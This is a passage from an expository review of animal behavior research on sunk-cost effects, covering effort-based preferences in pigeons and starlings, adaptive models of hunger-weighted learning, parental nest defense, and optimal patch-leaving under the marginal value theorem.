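The broader prediction has some support. Zentall (2023), in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, reviews his laboratory's experiments. Pigeons preferred a signal for food that had followed a delay over one that had not, and a signal from trials that began without food over one from trials that began with food. *Pigeons shift their preference toward locations of food that take more effort* tested places instead of colored signals. The experimenters found which of two feeders each pigeon preferred, then required one peck for food from that feeder and 30 for food from the other. The birds' original preference weakened. It did not weaken in the same way when the pigeons got food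 from both feeders regardless of effort, which suggests that the link between effort and place mattered.

### Failures to find the pigeon effect

Other laboratories have had trouble replicating the original result. In 2007, Marco Vasconcelos, Peter Urcuioli and Karen Lionello-DeNolf reported five experiments modeled closely on the original. They varied the colors and the birds' previous experience, and sometimes raised the high requirement to 40 pecks. The pigeons' choices between the two food colors did not differ reliably from chance in any of the five experiments.

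A laboratory in New Zealand got a more puzzling result the next year. Its pigeons chose the color from the 20-peck trials 81 percent of the time if they had not pecked just before the test, 63 percent if they had pecked once, and 41 percent if they had pecked 20 times. They seemed to pick whichever color usually came after something different from what they had just done. If so, such a test may not measure how much a bird values a color.

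Zentall's side replied that the birds in the 2007 experiments had not had enough training, since the effect may take 30 or more extra sessions to appear. *Extensive Training is Insufficient to Produce the Work-Ethic Effect in Pigeons* (Vasconcelos and Urcuioli, 2009) tested this with pigeons given at least 60. One of its two experiments used the original procedure, and the other used a procedure like the one that had worked with starlings. Neither produced a significant preference for the color that followed more work.

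Too little training is therefore unlikely to explain the failures, especially since the original experiment used only 20 extra sessions. Clement and colleagues also mention a preliminary version that found no consistent preference. They thought the birds might not have learned to compare two colors because the birds had seen only one at a time. But the starlings also learned about their colors separately, and they still showed a preference. Zentall has reported the pigeon effect several times under varied conditions, so it may be real but depend on details that nobody has identified, which makes it a weak basis for a general theory of effort and value.

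Meindl (2012), in *Understanding preference shifts*, reviewed both literatures, found limitations in both explanations and offered a third. It relies on what behavior analysts call motivating operations, events that temporarily change how rewarding something is, such as depriving an animal of food. This describes what hunger and effort might have in common, but it doesn't specify which unpleasant events should have the effect.

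### Work matters to starlings, waiting does not

The two theories make different predictions about waiting, which can be unpleasant but uses much less energy than flying. In *How costs affect preferences*, Aw, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2011) compared waiting with flying in three experiments with starlings. In two experiments, one color followed a longer delay than the other, and one of these also used a signal to show the bird which delay it was in. In the other experiment, three colors followed different numbers of flights. In all the tests, the birds chose between colors without having to wait or fly.

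The starlings were indifferent between colors that had followed different delays, but they preferred colors that had followed more flying, both when they had just learned the task and after much more training. Their preferences also showed what economists call strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if a bird prefers the high-effort color to the medium one, and the medium one to the low, it prefers the high to the low at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. One would expect this if each color had a single value that depended on the work before it.

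Aw and colleagues take this as support for their energy-based account, which they suggest may explain why experiments on contrast give such unreliable results. Pecking a disk 20 times may be tedious for a pigeon but use little energy. Kacelnik and colleagues list pigeons among the animals that prefer food they met when hungrier, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, pigeons learn the same way starlings do, and the work in the pecking experiments took too little energy.

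A defender of contrast could answer that the starlings disliked flying more than waiting. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to find a delay and a number of flights that starlings avoid equally strongly, then test whether only the flights make them value what follows more. Zentall's finding that pigeons prefer signals that follow a delay also counts against an explanation based only on energy spent, if other laboratories can repeat it.

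The energy account also seems to predict too small an effect. A dozen extra one-meter flights probably use a small share of a starling's reserves. On the square-root curve, an animal that burns 1 percent of its reserves values its next small meal only about half a percent more, which seems too little to produce a clear preference. The true curve could be much steeper for a hungry bird, or the relevant state might be something that changes faster than its reserves, such as fatigue. Both possibilities are compatible with the energy account, but each makes it harder to distinguish from the idea that food feels better after hard work.

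Another starling experiment suggests that something other than energy can also affect stored values. Kacelnik and colleagues describe birds trained with two options in one setting, with delays of 5 and 10 seconds before food, and two in another, with delays of 10 and 20 seconds. The birds met each option on its own during training, so they made no choices. When the experimenters later offered the two 10-second options together, the birds preferred the one that had been the faster of its pair. Their pecking showed that they expected food after 10 seconds in both cases.

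The birds still remembered the actual delays. When offered the better option from each setting, they preferred a 5-second delay to a 10-second one. They had no preference between a 10-second option that had been the worse of its pair and a 14-second option that had been the better of its pair. Kacelnik and colleagues propose that the bird remembers both an option's delay and whether the option was better or worse than what else it might have met in that setting. This is a kind of contrast, but between trials rather than between the start and end of a single trial. It makes the two theories harder to separate strictly, because the researchers who favor state-dependent valuation also need relative improvement to explain some of their own results.

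### Why these experiments do not show persistence

All of these preference tests involve utilization decisions rather than progress decisions. No starling was interrupted after 12 of its 16 flights and allowed to quit, so the tests leave open whether an animal would continue a bad project because of what it had already put in.

These results also don't show that the animals like hard work. Kacelnik and colleagues object to the name "work ethic" because the birds choose to get for free what they used to have to work for. In the numerical example above, an animal would prefer the light that follows the long trip, but if it had to make one of the trips, it would do better to take the short one. It would choose the short trip if it had learned the value of each trip as a whole. An animal can therefore prefer a reward that once took more work and still avoid that work whenever possible.

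The two kinds of decision also differ in when the animal puts in effort or time. A starling choosing between colors relies on its experience over many earlier trials and has not yet put any effort or time into the present one. The two mice waiting for a pellet differ in how long they have waited on this occasion. If they have had the same training with the same kind of pellet, then under state-dependent valuation they have the same stored value for it. The theory therefore doesn't predict that the mouse that has waited 15 seconds will be more reluctant to leave than the one that has waited 5.

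The original pigeon experiment also tested whether effort on the present trial affected choice, because some choices came immediately after 20 pecks and others after one. The birds chose the food color from the high-effort trials 65 percent of the time after 20 pecks and 73 percent after one. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to what we would expect if fresh effort made the high-effort option more attractive.

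Stored values could still encourage persistence indirectly. Suppose a long job and a short job each have their own signal for the last stage, with the same amount of work left. The long job's signal always comes after more effort, so an animal might learn to value it more and be less willing to quit when it appears. To an observer, this would look like a reluctance to waste the effort already made. An experimenter could test between the two explanations by using the same signal for the last stage of both jobs, so that the animal had only one stored value for it.

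## The case that history-dependent valuation is a good rule for foragers

A starling that prefers a slower source of food because it fed there when hungry loses time on every visit. If such losses were common in the wild, natural selection should have removed the preference. Some biologists think it survives because the learning rule that produces it does more good than harm over a bird's life. They are defending history-dependent valuation, in which an option's value depends on how the animal obtained or encountered it, beyond what that history reveals about the future.

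These biologists judge a decision rule by how well it performs in the environments where it evolved, and they call a rule that suits those environments ecologically rational. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, by Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, gives the example of the noisy miner, a bird that eats invertebrates and nectar. When it hunts invertebrates, which hide and move around, it follows rules about how to move. When it looks for nectar, it relies on its memory for places, because flowers stay where they are and soon run dry. A miner that avoids the flower it has just emptied would miss food if an experimenter kept refilling that flower, but in the wild this habit saves it wasted trips.

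### Hunger as evidence about the environment

In 2012 John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston published a model in which selection favors animals that learn more from food they eat when hungry. The environment changes slowly between good and sparse conditions, and the best option differs between the two. The animal can't observe the current condition. It has only its energy reserves and a stored value for each option to guide it, and it updates those values as it feeds.

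An animal's reserves help predict how much food will be available because they reflect recent conditions, which tend to continue. Suppose good and sparse periods are equally common, and an animal is hungry on 80 percent of days in a sparse period and 20 percent of days in a good one. If the animal is hungry today, there is an 80 percent chance that food is sparse. If each period has a 5 percent chance of ending on any given day, and so lasts 20 days on average, the chance that food will be sparse tomorrow is still 77 percent. If conditions were instead set at random each day, that chance would be 50 percent whether or not the animal was hungry today.

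The animal in the model simply gives food more weight in its memory when its reserves are low, without doing this calculation. The figures below show how this weighting can help, though they are not from the model. They are for an animal that tries both options in good and sparse times and is hungry only in sparse times.

| | Food in good times | Food in sparse times | Plain average | Average if food counts double when hungry |
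|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky option | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Safe option | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

An animal that goes by the plain average chooses the risky option and finds nothing in sparse times, when it is most likely to starve. An animal that counts food double when hungry chooses the safe option, so it eats less overall but gets food when food may save its life. Fawcett and colleagues, who include all three modelers, say selection favors the rule because a correct choice matters most for survival when conditions are poor.

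History-dependent valuation produces the preference seen in the laboratory. If two sources each supply 3 units and the animal meets one of them only when hungry, it stores a value of 6 for that source and 3 for the other. It would still prefer the source it met when hungry even if the other supplied 5. In the wild, hunger would have been a clue to the conditions in which each source was useful. The bird has no way of knowing that in the laboratory the clue is worthless because the experimenter decides when it is hungry.

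The model is about hunger and only partly extends to effort. Hard work lowers an animal's reserves, and having to travel far for every meal is a sign that food is sparse. But an animal can also be tired for reasons unrelated to the food supply, such as having just escaped a predator. An animal that responds to low reserves whatever their cause would then wrongly treat them as a sign that food is sparse.

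### Simpler rules that do better

Halpern and Seeman (2018), in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, propose a much simpler rule, based on limits to how much an animal can compute, that performs better than the 2012 rule in the same environment. A simple rule need not involve stored values. An animal could, for instance, take the risky option until it had a run of bad luck and then switch to the safe one, or always take the safe option.

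The table above suggests how even a fixed choice could do well. Giving extra weight to food eaten when hungry was meant to make the animal choose safely when safety matters most. An animal that always chooses safely gets that benefit without having to learn, and avoids the mistakes a learner makes.

Halpern and Seeman reasonably conclude that anyone who says selection favored the valuation rule has to show that it is in some sense better than the simpler rule. McNamara and his coauthors showed that if animals learn by storing values, they can benefit from letting hunger affect the values they store. This is a much weaker result than showing that animals in such an environment should store values in the first place.

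The weaker claim may be enough to explain the bias, because selection can only act on variants that arise. If the ancestors of starlings already learned by storing values, a mutation that made hunger count for more would be a small change, unlike replacing the whole system. An animal also can't always take the safe option unless it knows which option is safe, and a starling that meets a new kind of prey (or a colored key in a laboratory) has to learn this. If it treated whatever had fed it in hard times as safe, it would show the same preference as an animal with the 2012 rule, but for a different reason.

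So after the reply, the hunger preference has no demonstrated advantage over a simpler alternative, even in the environment designed to explain it. To restore the argument, a modeler would need to create an environment where options come and go, so that animals have to keep learning, and show that animals that give more weight to food eaten when hungry still outlive the rest.

### Meeting food one item at a time

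Another defense of history-dependent valuation is based on the fact that foragers often come across food one item at a time. A starling feeds by walking through short grass and probing for grubs. When it finds signs of one, it can dig or walk on. It rarely has to choose between two at once.

Freidin and Kacelnik (2011), in *Rational Choice, Context Dependence, and the Value of Information in European Starlings*, tested both kinds of decision with eight birds. Each of four signals led to two food pellets, after a delay of 3, 8, 13 or 35 seconds. The birds met the 3-second and 8-second signals in a rich setting and the 13-second and 35-second signals in a poor one. On some trials a bird met a single signal and could either wait for the food or reject it and go straight to the next trial. On others it chose between two signals, sometimes the 8-second and 13-second ones.

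When the bird meets one signal at a time, the right decision depends on the setting. Each search takes about 2 seconds and finds either signal with equal probability. In the rich setting, a bird that waits only for the 3-second signal needs two searches on average to find it, so it eats every 7 seconds. It should therefore reject the 8-second signal. In the poor setting, a bird that waits only for the 13-second signal eats every 17 seconds, so it should accept that signal and reject the 35-second one. Freidin and Kacelnik calculate that a bird that makes these choices gets food 17 percent faster than one that accepts every signal. When the 8-second and 13-second signals appear together, though, the bird should take the 8-second one in either setting.

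The experimenters then varied how easily the birds could tell the settings apart. The color of the light that started each trial matched the setting in one condition but not in the other. The starlings preferred the 8-second signal to the 13-second one without this color cue, but had no reliable preference with it. The cue did improve their decisions about single signals. With it, they rejected the 8-second signal more often in the rich setting and accepted the 13-second signal more often in the poor one. Their pecking showed that they knew which signal was faster with or without the cue, so the cue changed how much they valued each signal rather than how long they expected to wait.

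The experiment shows that a single way of valuing food can help a bird decide whether to accept one item but hurt its choice between two. The experiment was small, and the improvement in rejecting the 8-second signal only just reached statistical significance. The mistakes also waste different amounts of time. Accepting the 8-second signal in the rich setting wastes about 1 second, and rejecting the 13-second signal in the poor setting wastes about 4, but choosing the 13-second signal over the 8-second one wastes 5. With these delays, the rule saves time overall only if a bird meets single items more often than pairs. That is likely for starlings, but Freidin and Kacelnik acknowledge that nobody has measured how often any species faces each kind of decision in the wild.

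*Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2013) applies the same reasoning to effort and hunger. A bird will usually be hungrier when it eats prey that takes longer to find, so it may overvalue that prey when it sees two kinds together. But such encounters may be too rare for selection to produce a way of learning that is immune to the error. *Choosing fast and simply* (Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik, 2020) gives this some support. It reports further evidence for the race model, in which a bird does not work out its preference at the moment of choice, as one would expect if it handles the occasional choice with a mechanism built for single encounters.

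None of this gives an animal a reason to finish what it has started. The setting affects what else the bird could find, so a bird that rejects the 8-second signal in good surroundings is responding to what it could find next, regardless of how it chooses when two signals appear together.

### Models in which honoring sunk costs pays

Economists have built models in which persistence itself can be useful. *The Evolutionary Logic of Honoring Sunk Costs* (Eswaran and Neary, 2013) treats it as a defense against temptation. Suppose someone has cleared and planted a field, and 4 more units of work will produce a crop worth 10, a gain of 6. Then she gets the chance to gain 4 right away if she abandons the field. She would do better to finish. But if the temptation makes her discount both the crop and the remaining work to 60 percent of their value, finishing seems worth only 3.6, and she leaves.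 If the remaining work felt like 3 units instead of 4, finishing would seem worth 4.2, and she would stay.

In their model, selection therefore makes the remaining work feel easier than it is. The drawback is that people work too hard on projects when nothing tempts them away. But this bias isn't necessarily a sunk-cost effect, because someone who had invested less in an equally promising field might be just as reluctant to leave. Eswaran and Neary say the bias need not grow with the amount invested, and in their numerical example it first grows and then shrinks. In their second model, which is about contests, selection makes producers underestimate how hard it is to defend what they have made and makes intruders overestimate how hard it is to take it. They think this fits the behavior of territorial animals.

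Höffler (2005), in *Why humans care about sunk costs while animals don't*, considers a different benefit of persisting with a mistake. An individual makes a first decision, then learns something about the world, and can either adjust or stick with the decision. Sticking with it lowers the individual's payoff, and does so most for those who chose badly at the start, so bad first decisions die out sooner. Höffler calls this "self-punishment".

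Faster adaptation doesn't help an animal population, as some invented growth rates show. Suppose a flexible population and a stubborn one start at the same size, and half of each makes the better first decision. In the flexible population, that half grows by 10 percent per generation and the other half by 8 percent. In the stubborn population, the figures are 9 and 4 percent, since even the better decision sometimes needs correcting. After 50 generations, 91 percent of the stubborn population makes the better first decision, compared with 71 percent of the flexible one, but there are only about half as many stubborn animals. The stubborn population adapted faster because more of its members left no descendants.

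Höffler finds that a population that commits the sunk-cost fallacy is always smaller than one that doesn't, and concludes that animals can never benefit from it. People might benefit if they dislike risk and a bad first decision occasionally leads to disaster, because learning sooner to avoid that decision is then worth a lower average payoff. So in this model, the fallacy can help only learners who care about more than their average payoff. Höffler also set out to explain why animals do not show the effect, but the experiments with rodents have since put that premise in doubt.

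Past spending can also be useful information for someone who has forgotten why they started a project. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) models an investor who remembers what a project cost to start but not how much profit she expected. If profit forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 20 and she starts any project whose forecast exceeds its starting cost, then projects that cost 2 to start had an average forecast of 11, and those that cost 10 had an average forecast of 15. If each costs another 13 to finish, she should abandon the first kind and complete the second. The effect reverses if a high starting cost is a sign of high costs later. In the paper's experiment, people who could see all the figures were less likely to finish projects that had cost more to start, but people who had to remember the expected profit were roughly 20 to 30 percent more likely to finish them. *A Theory of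 Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) notes that this explanation is limited because people also respond to unexpected costs that arise after the first decision, which contain no information about why they made it.

### An adaptive rule or a tolerated by-product

Animals might value food according to their past hunger because doing so improves their later choices, as in the 2012 model. Or the bias might be a by-product of something else that selection favors, one that does too little harm for selection to remove it. Finding the preference in a laboratory test can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict it.

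The bias can easily arise without a changing environment. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes a simulated animal that learns from prediction errors, the differences between the reward it gets and the reward it expected. In the model, these errors depend on the animal's hunger, and this alone reproduces the preference for options met when hungry, whatever the animal's hunger at the time of the test. An animal needs food to be more rewarding when it is hungry so that it will eat. If the same signal also trains its memory, the bias follows, even if the bias never helps the animal choose.

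Effort may work in a similar way. *The neuroscience behind the sunk cost effect* (Stanford, 2026) describes experiments in which Neir Eshel and colleagues made mice poke their noses into a hole up to nearly 50 times, or risk a foot shock, to get sugar water or direct stimulation of dopamine release. Dopamine is a brain chemical that reinforces whatever the animal has just done. The mice released more of it when a reward had taken more effort or risk, and a later study found that effort has this effect through another chemical, acetylcholine. Eshel suggests that where food usually takes hard work, animals may need the extra dopamine to make them work that hard again. If so, a preference for the reward that used to be harder to get, even when both are now easy to get, would be a side effect. An experimenter could test this by blocking the acetylcholine signal and seeing whether mice then give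 up sooner on food that takes many pokes.

Fawcett and colleagues accept that showing a bias would be beneficial in some environment does not rule out other explanations, and they propose two kinds of test, one of which is to compare species. If such biases are adaptations to changing conditions, they should be stronger in animals that depend on patchy, short-lived food, such as fruit and nectar, than in grazers, whose food is widespread and changes little. The preference for food met when hungry appears in birds, fish and locusts, which suggests a general feature of learning more than an adaptation to one way of life. But the experiments used different species, tasks and levels of hunger, so they can't show whether the strength of the preference varies as the theory predicts.

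The other test is to let fast-breeding animals, such as fruit flies or nematode worms, evolve under controlled conditions. Some populations could live through long periods of plentiful food and long periods of scarcity, while others get the same amount of food overall but in a supply that changes at random from day to day. If hunger improves learning because it is evidence about the future, the bias should weaken in the second group, where hunger is no longer such evidence. If the bias persists equally in both groups, despite heritable differences in it between individuals, slow changes in the food supply probably don't explain why it survives.

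## Do parents defend older offspring for past investment or future value?

Many birds and fish defend their young more fiercely as the young grow. A bird that slips quietly off its eggs when a predator comes may scream at or strike the same predator two weeks later, when the nest holds large chicks. Trivers's explanation is that parents have invested more in older young, while Dawkins and Carlisle's is that older young are more likely to survive to breed. Older young have usually received more care, so both explanations predict that defense will increase as the young age, and a biologist can't choose between them just by watching parents through a season.

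Suppose a predator approaches a nest of four young, and a parent's defense raises each one's chance of surviving the visit by 0.5. If the young are old enough to have a 0.6 chance of then reaching independence, defense gains the parent 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 offspring on average. If they are younger and have a 0.3 chance, it gains 0.6. Suppose also that the parent can expect three more offspring from future breeding, which biologists call its residual reproductive value. Ignoring any harm to the present brood from losing a parent, a risk *r* of dying reduces the parent's expected future offspring by 3*r*. The parent should therefore accept a risk of up to 1.2/3 = 0.4 for the older brood and 0.6/3 = 0.2 for the younger one. The older brood justifies twice the risk because its young are more likely to reach independence, regardless of past care.

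### Sparrows with no time to start again

In *Do Savannah Sparrows Commit the Concorde Fallacy?*, Weatherhead (1979) used the short summer on the coast of Hudson Bay to test whether future prospects affect how hard parents defend a nest. Only pairs that lose a nest early in the season have time to build another there. If prospects determine defense, parents should defend hardest once it is too late to start again, and pairs that nest late should reach that peak at an earlier stage of nesting.

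In 169 trials at 20 nests, Weatherhead knelt within a meter of the nest, counted each parent's alarm calls for a minute and estimated how close the parent came. Neither prediction was well supported. The number of days a pair still had for renesting explained less than 3 percent of the variation in calling, while calls increased as the nest got older. Male calling tracked the number of days since renesting had become impossible. But at 11 of the 20 nests, renesting became impossible 13 to 16 days after the first egg, about when the eggs hatch and males begin feeding the young, so either change could explain the males' calling.

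Weatherhead relied more on a difference between the sexes. A pair shares one brood, so both parents should have the same amount at stake, yet females called more than males at every stage and nearly always came closer. Females had already invested more in eggs and incubation. When Weatherhead removed eight males around hatching, all eight females kept feeding the young alone, at a much higher rate than usual. Two males left alone with young went back to advertising their territories, and the young died within a day, though males may be unable to keep chicks warm overnight.

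The stakes may not have been equal for males and females, however. A male is less certain that the young are his, which lowers the benefit he can expect from defending them. Females may also have had fewer chances to breed again, since 56 percent of banded males but only 32 percent of banded females were seen the next year. Weatherhead thought females were just harder to spot. He pointed out that few territories lacked a nest, whereas there should have been many unmated males if males lived longer.

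Weatherhead did not reject Dawkins and Carlisle's logic. Where weather and survival are hard to predict, a parent's past investment may be its most reliable guide to what a nest is worth. If so, parents should rely on it less where the future is easier to predict.

### Parents that learn the observer is harmless

Weatherhead visited each nest more than eight times on average, and these repeated visits could themselves explain the rise in defense. Each time, the bird called at an intruder and the intruder went away. Knight and Temple, in *Why Does Intensity of Avian Nest Defense Increase During the Nesting Cycle?* (1986), suggested that such visits reward parents for defending the nest and teach them that the observer won't hurt them.

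Knight and Temple studied nest defense in American robins and red-winged blackbirds in Madison, Wisconsin, visiting some nests once, at various stages, and others every three days. At each visit a person stood by the nest for three minutes, and the blackbirds also faced a stuffed raccoon. At nests visited once, only one of 14 measures of defense rose with the age of the nest as expected, and male blackbirds kept slightly farther from the raccoon at older nests. At nests visited repeatedly, parents called more, came closer and attacked more often as the visits went on. When the chicks were 9 to 12 days old, the researchers counted 1,244 dives and strikes at the repeatedly visited nests and 21 dives at the others.

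The analysis of the repeatedly visited group included only nests that fledged at least one chick, which may have favored bold parents. But the two groups reacted similarly on a first visit, and initial boldness wouldn't explain why the same parents grew more aggressive. The evidence that defense didn't change with offspring age at nests visited once is weaker. With seven or eight nests at each stage and wide variation among birds, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of age.

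A much larger study, *A Classic Question Revisited in Red-winged Blackbirds* (Shew, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2016), suggests that parents defend older nests more aggressively even when no earlier visit could have emboldened them. Shew and colleagues scored parents' aggression from 0 to 4 on 4,518 visits to 1,330 nests in Illinois. Nest age was the strongest predictor for both sexes, ahead of the number of visits and the date. It also predicted aggression on first visits, when an increase of one standard deviation in nest age roughly doubled the odds of a higher score for males and raised them by about three quarters for females. Repeated visits did seem to make males bolder. The earlier studies they reviewed are divided, with a few favoring Knight and Temple's explanation that repeated visits embolden parents and several finding no clear support for it.

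So the rise with age is probably real in these blackbirds, but it isn't universal. *Intensity of Nest Defense of White‐Winged Choughs* (2025) reports that this Australian bird's defense nearly doubled between nest building and incubation, then showed no clear further change. *The nest defence by the red-backed shrike Lanius collurio* (2018) reports that experiments usually show a gradual rise, although its own findings fit better with defense that depends on how vulnerable the young are.

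Kites in Delhi are a more telling exception. In *Offspring defense by an urban raptor responds to human subsidies* (2018), parents defended more strongly as the breeding cycle went on, then less strongly near its end, especially after the young had left the nest. Future value can explain this decline, because young that can escape on their own gain less from being defended. A parent's total past care can't go down, so it doesn't explain the decline by itself. In the example above, if defense added only 0.1 to the survival of four fledged young, and 90 percent of the survivors reached independence, the parent should accept a risk of no more than 0.12.

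### Changing the brood or the length of care

Experimenters have also tried to vary either a brood's value or the care it has received while holding the other constant. In *Parental investment strategies determined by expected benefits* (1979), Robertson and Biermann altered the clutches in 43 red-winged blackbird nests so that they held from one to five eggs. The females had originally laid similar numbers of eggs and had incubated for about the same time. Robertson and Biermann then wrapped a rubber snake around the plants supporting the nest, with its head in the nest cup. The females were more aggressive when they could expect a greater benefit from the brood.

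This is good evidence that parents respond to how many young they have. It would also be evidence against the past-investment explanation if incubating five eggs took no more energy than incubating one. Robertson and Biermann thought the difference was small, but a study of starlings published two years later found that larger clutches take more energy to keep warm. The females with more eggs in Robertson and Biermann's study may therefore have invested more.

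In *Risk taking by red-winged blackbirds and the Concorde fallacy* (1982), Weatherhead varied the females' past care while keeping the expected benefit the same. To do this, Weatherhead swapped clutches of equal size between nests started four to eight days apart, so that females incubated for anywhere from 6 to 17 days instead of the usual 11 or 12. When the chicks were 6 to 11 days old, females that had incubated longer defended them more strongly on only one of two measures, alarm calls and distance from the observer.

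This comes closer to a sunk-cost effect than the sparrow study, since the chicks were equally valuable whichever female cared for them. But a female may judge her chicks' age by how long she has been caring for them, which would work in an undisturbed nest and mislead her only after the swap. Longer incubation might also have worn the females out, although they reared their chicks no less successfully. Weatherhead found evidence both for and against the age explanation, and concluded that nobody had yet shown that parents invest in the best way for their future reproduction.

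### When care uses up the parent

Caring for young may wear parents out, which creates a problem for all such tests. As Sargent and Gross pointed out, past care would then lower a parent's residual reproductive value. In the example, a parent that could once expect three more offspring might expect only 2.4 after weeks of hard work. It should then accept a risk of 1.2/2.4 = 0.5 for the older brood instead of 0.4. So past care can lead a parent to defend its young more even if the parent is entirely forward-looking.

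In 1985 Sargent and Gross proposed an experiment with three groups of parents to vary past care and brood size separately. The experimenter removes some of the young from one group early, before the parents have done much work, and from another group later, when they have done most of it. A third group keeps its whole brood. For the design to work, early care must take more work for a larger brood, but defense in the later test must not.

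Bluegill sunfish are well suited to testing this question. The male guards the nest alone and fans water over the eggs for the two or three days until they hatch. He fans harder when there are more eggs, but guarding the nest site takes about the same effort however many young are in it. Coleman, Gross and Sargent (1985), in *Parental investment decision rules*, ran the experiment in an Ontario lake and assigned nests to the groups at random. The day after the later removal, a snorkeler moved a model bluegill, representing a threat to the young, around the edge of each nest for 30 seconds and counted the male's bites. Coleman and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the bite counts, and the figures below are converted back to bites.

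| Treatment | Males | Young left | Past care | Typical bites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the eggs taken after spawning | 7 | Few | Less | 3 |
| Half the young taken after hatching | 25 | Few | More | 8 |
| None taken | 18 | Many | More | 15 |

All three groups defended their broods differently. The two groups with reduced broods would have defended equally if males responded only to the number of young, and late removal would have had no effect if they responded only to past care. Coleman and colleagues therefore concluded that males use both brood size and past investment. Each male faced the model only twice, both times on the same day, so males growing bolder over repeated tests can't explain the differences. Disturbance from the scoop can't easily explain them either, because sham removals had no detectable effect.

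The explanation based on lost future offspring has weaker support. Males that had fanned more eggs should have been in worse condition, but Coleman and colleagues found no difference in weight for a given length. They suggest that fish may retain water as they lose energy, and that scraped fins and lost scales may also matter, but they didn't measure any of these. They also didn't weigh the males at the start, to avoid disturbing the colony.

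A simpler explanation is that males in the late-removal group may not have fully adjusted to losing half their young only a day before the test. If so, they would have defended as though the brood were somewhat larger than it was, which would put their level of defense between those of the other groups even if past care had no effect. Waiting longer between the removal and the test would help rule this out. The experiment also didn't test whether bluegills commit the Concorde fallacy, because Coleman and colleagues assume from the start that natural selection prevents it.

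### The argument over whether the fallacy misled biologists

In 1991 Coleman and Gross argued that biologists had been testing the wrong hypothesis for more than a decade by assuming that a parent commits the sunk-cost fallacy if its past investment affects its present investment. In a typical test they describe, some females incubate two eggs and others four, until the experimenter takes two eggs from each larger clutch. If the females that started with four then defend the nest more, the researcher concludes that they committed the fallacy. But those females have worked harder and can expect less from later broods, so a forward-looking parent in their position should also defend more.

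Coleman and Gross accept that the link between past investment and later broods can be weak. A parent that happens to find plenty of food can recover what it has spent, and changes in the environment can affect later broods more than anything the parent has done. Coleman and Gross still conclude that parents that respond to past investment are maximizing their lifetime reproductive success.

That claim is too strong, because the argument predicts only the direction in which past care should shift a parent's behavior, not the size of the shift. In the example, a parent whose expected offspring fall from 3 to 2.4 should accept a risk of 0.5 instead of 0.4. A parent that accepted a risk of 0.8 would be giving past care far too much weight. Distinguishing a justified shift from an excessive one requires an estimate of how much the care reduced the parent's expected offspring, and none of these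 experiments on nest defense provides one.

Jokela and Vuorisalo (1992), in *How to Rescue the Concorde Fallacy*, objected that Coleman and Gross were judging single decisions by their place in an animal's whole life. They argued that a bad decision is still a mistake even if the animal makes up for it later. They proposed that an animal commits the fallacy if it continues a well-defined activity after its cost exceeds its benefit. Coleman and Gross replied that defending a nest is such an activity, and that its immediate costs and benefits already include the parent's future offspring. They saw little value in a definition that left these out.

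It is unclear whether "cost" in the new definition includes what the animal has already spent. If it does, an animal would commit the fallacy by finishing something it should never have started, even if finishing is now worthwhile. If it covers only future costs, a parent's costs include the future offspring it puts at risk, and the two sides agree about what the parent should do. Jokela and Vuorisalo are right that later success doesn't excuse an earlier mistake, but Coleman and Gross's argument doesn't depend on the claim that it does.

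More recent evidence suggests that past care should have only a small effect on the risk a parent accepts. *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* (Winder et al., 2025) combined studies of reproductive effort and survival in birds. Parents survived slightly less well when experimenters enlarged their broods, but Winder and colleagues calculated that this would have a negligible effect on fitness. If extra care reduced a parent's expected future offspring by 2 percent, from 3 to 2.94, the acceptable risk in the example would rise only from 0.4 to about 0.41, a difference too small to detect by counting alarm calls.

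In most birds, caring for young therefore seems to reduce parents' survival too little to explain a strong response to past care. The reduction seems larger in species that lay small clutches, and care might also reduce the number of young that parents produce later. For Weatherhead's blackbirds, this makes it more likely that the females were using time spent on the nest to judge the age of their chicks, or valuing past investment for its own sake. Bluegills may be different, because males of a closely related sunfish lose 9 percent of their weight while caring for one brood, about three quarters of it while fanning the eggs, and a male bluegill may have to breed again the same summer.

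## Does a costly journey make foragers stay too long?

None of the nest-defense experiments could show how strongly a parent should respond to the care it has already given. With foragers, however, biologists can calculate the best time to leave a patch and compare it with what the animal does. A patch is a place, such as a berry bush, where food gets harder to find as the animal eats. Foragers tend to stay longer in each patch when patches are far apart. An animal that gave no weight to the journey behind it would also do this, so longer stays alone don't show that foragers are trying to make a long journey worthwhile.

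### When to leave a patch

In *The marginal value theorem (usually) tells you when it is time*, Wolfe uses the example of someone picking berries. The last few ripe berries on a bush are slow to find, so she might fill her basket faster by moving to the next bush before she has picked them all. According to the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov worked out in 1976, a forager should leave a patch of food when its rate of gain there falls to the best average rate it could get across the whole environment, counting travel time.

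Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, state this formally. Let *F*(*t*) be the food a forager gains in *t* seconds in a patch, and let *T* be the travel time between patches. If all patches are alike, the best stay *t* satisfies

*F*′(*t*) = *F*(*t*) / (*T* + *t*).

The left side is the forager's rate of gain at the moment it leaves, and the right side is its average rate over one trip and one stay.

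Suppose the gain is the square root of the time in the patch, so that the forager has 1 unit of food after 1 second, 2 after 4 seconds and 4 after 16. Its rate of gain at time *t* is then 1/(2√*t*), and the condition becomes

1/(2√*t*) = √*t* / (*T* + *t*).

Cross-multiplying gives *T* + *t* = 2*t*, so *t* = *T*. With this gain curve, the best stay equals the travel time.

| Travel time | Best stay | Food per patch | Average rate | Rate of gain on leaving |
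|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 seconds | 16 seconds | 4 | 4/32 = 0.125 | 0.125 |

The forager with the longer trips stays four times as long because leaving means another 16 seconds without food. After 4 seconds in the patch, it is still gaining 0.25 units per second, twice what it can average by moving on.

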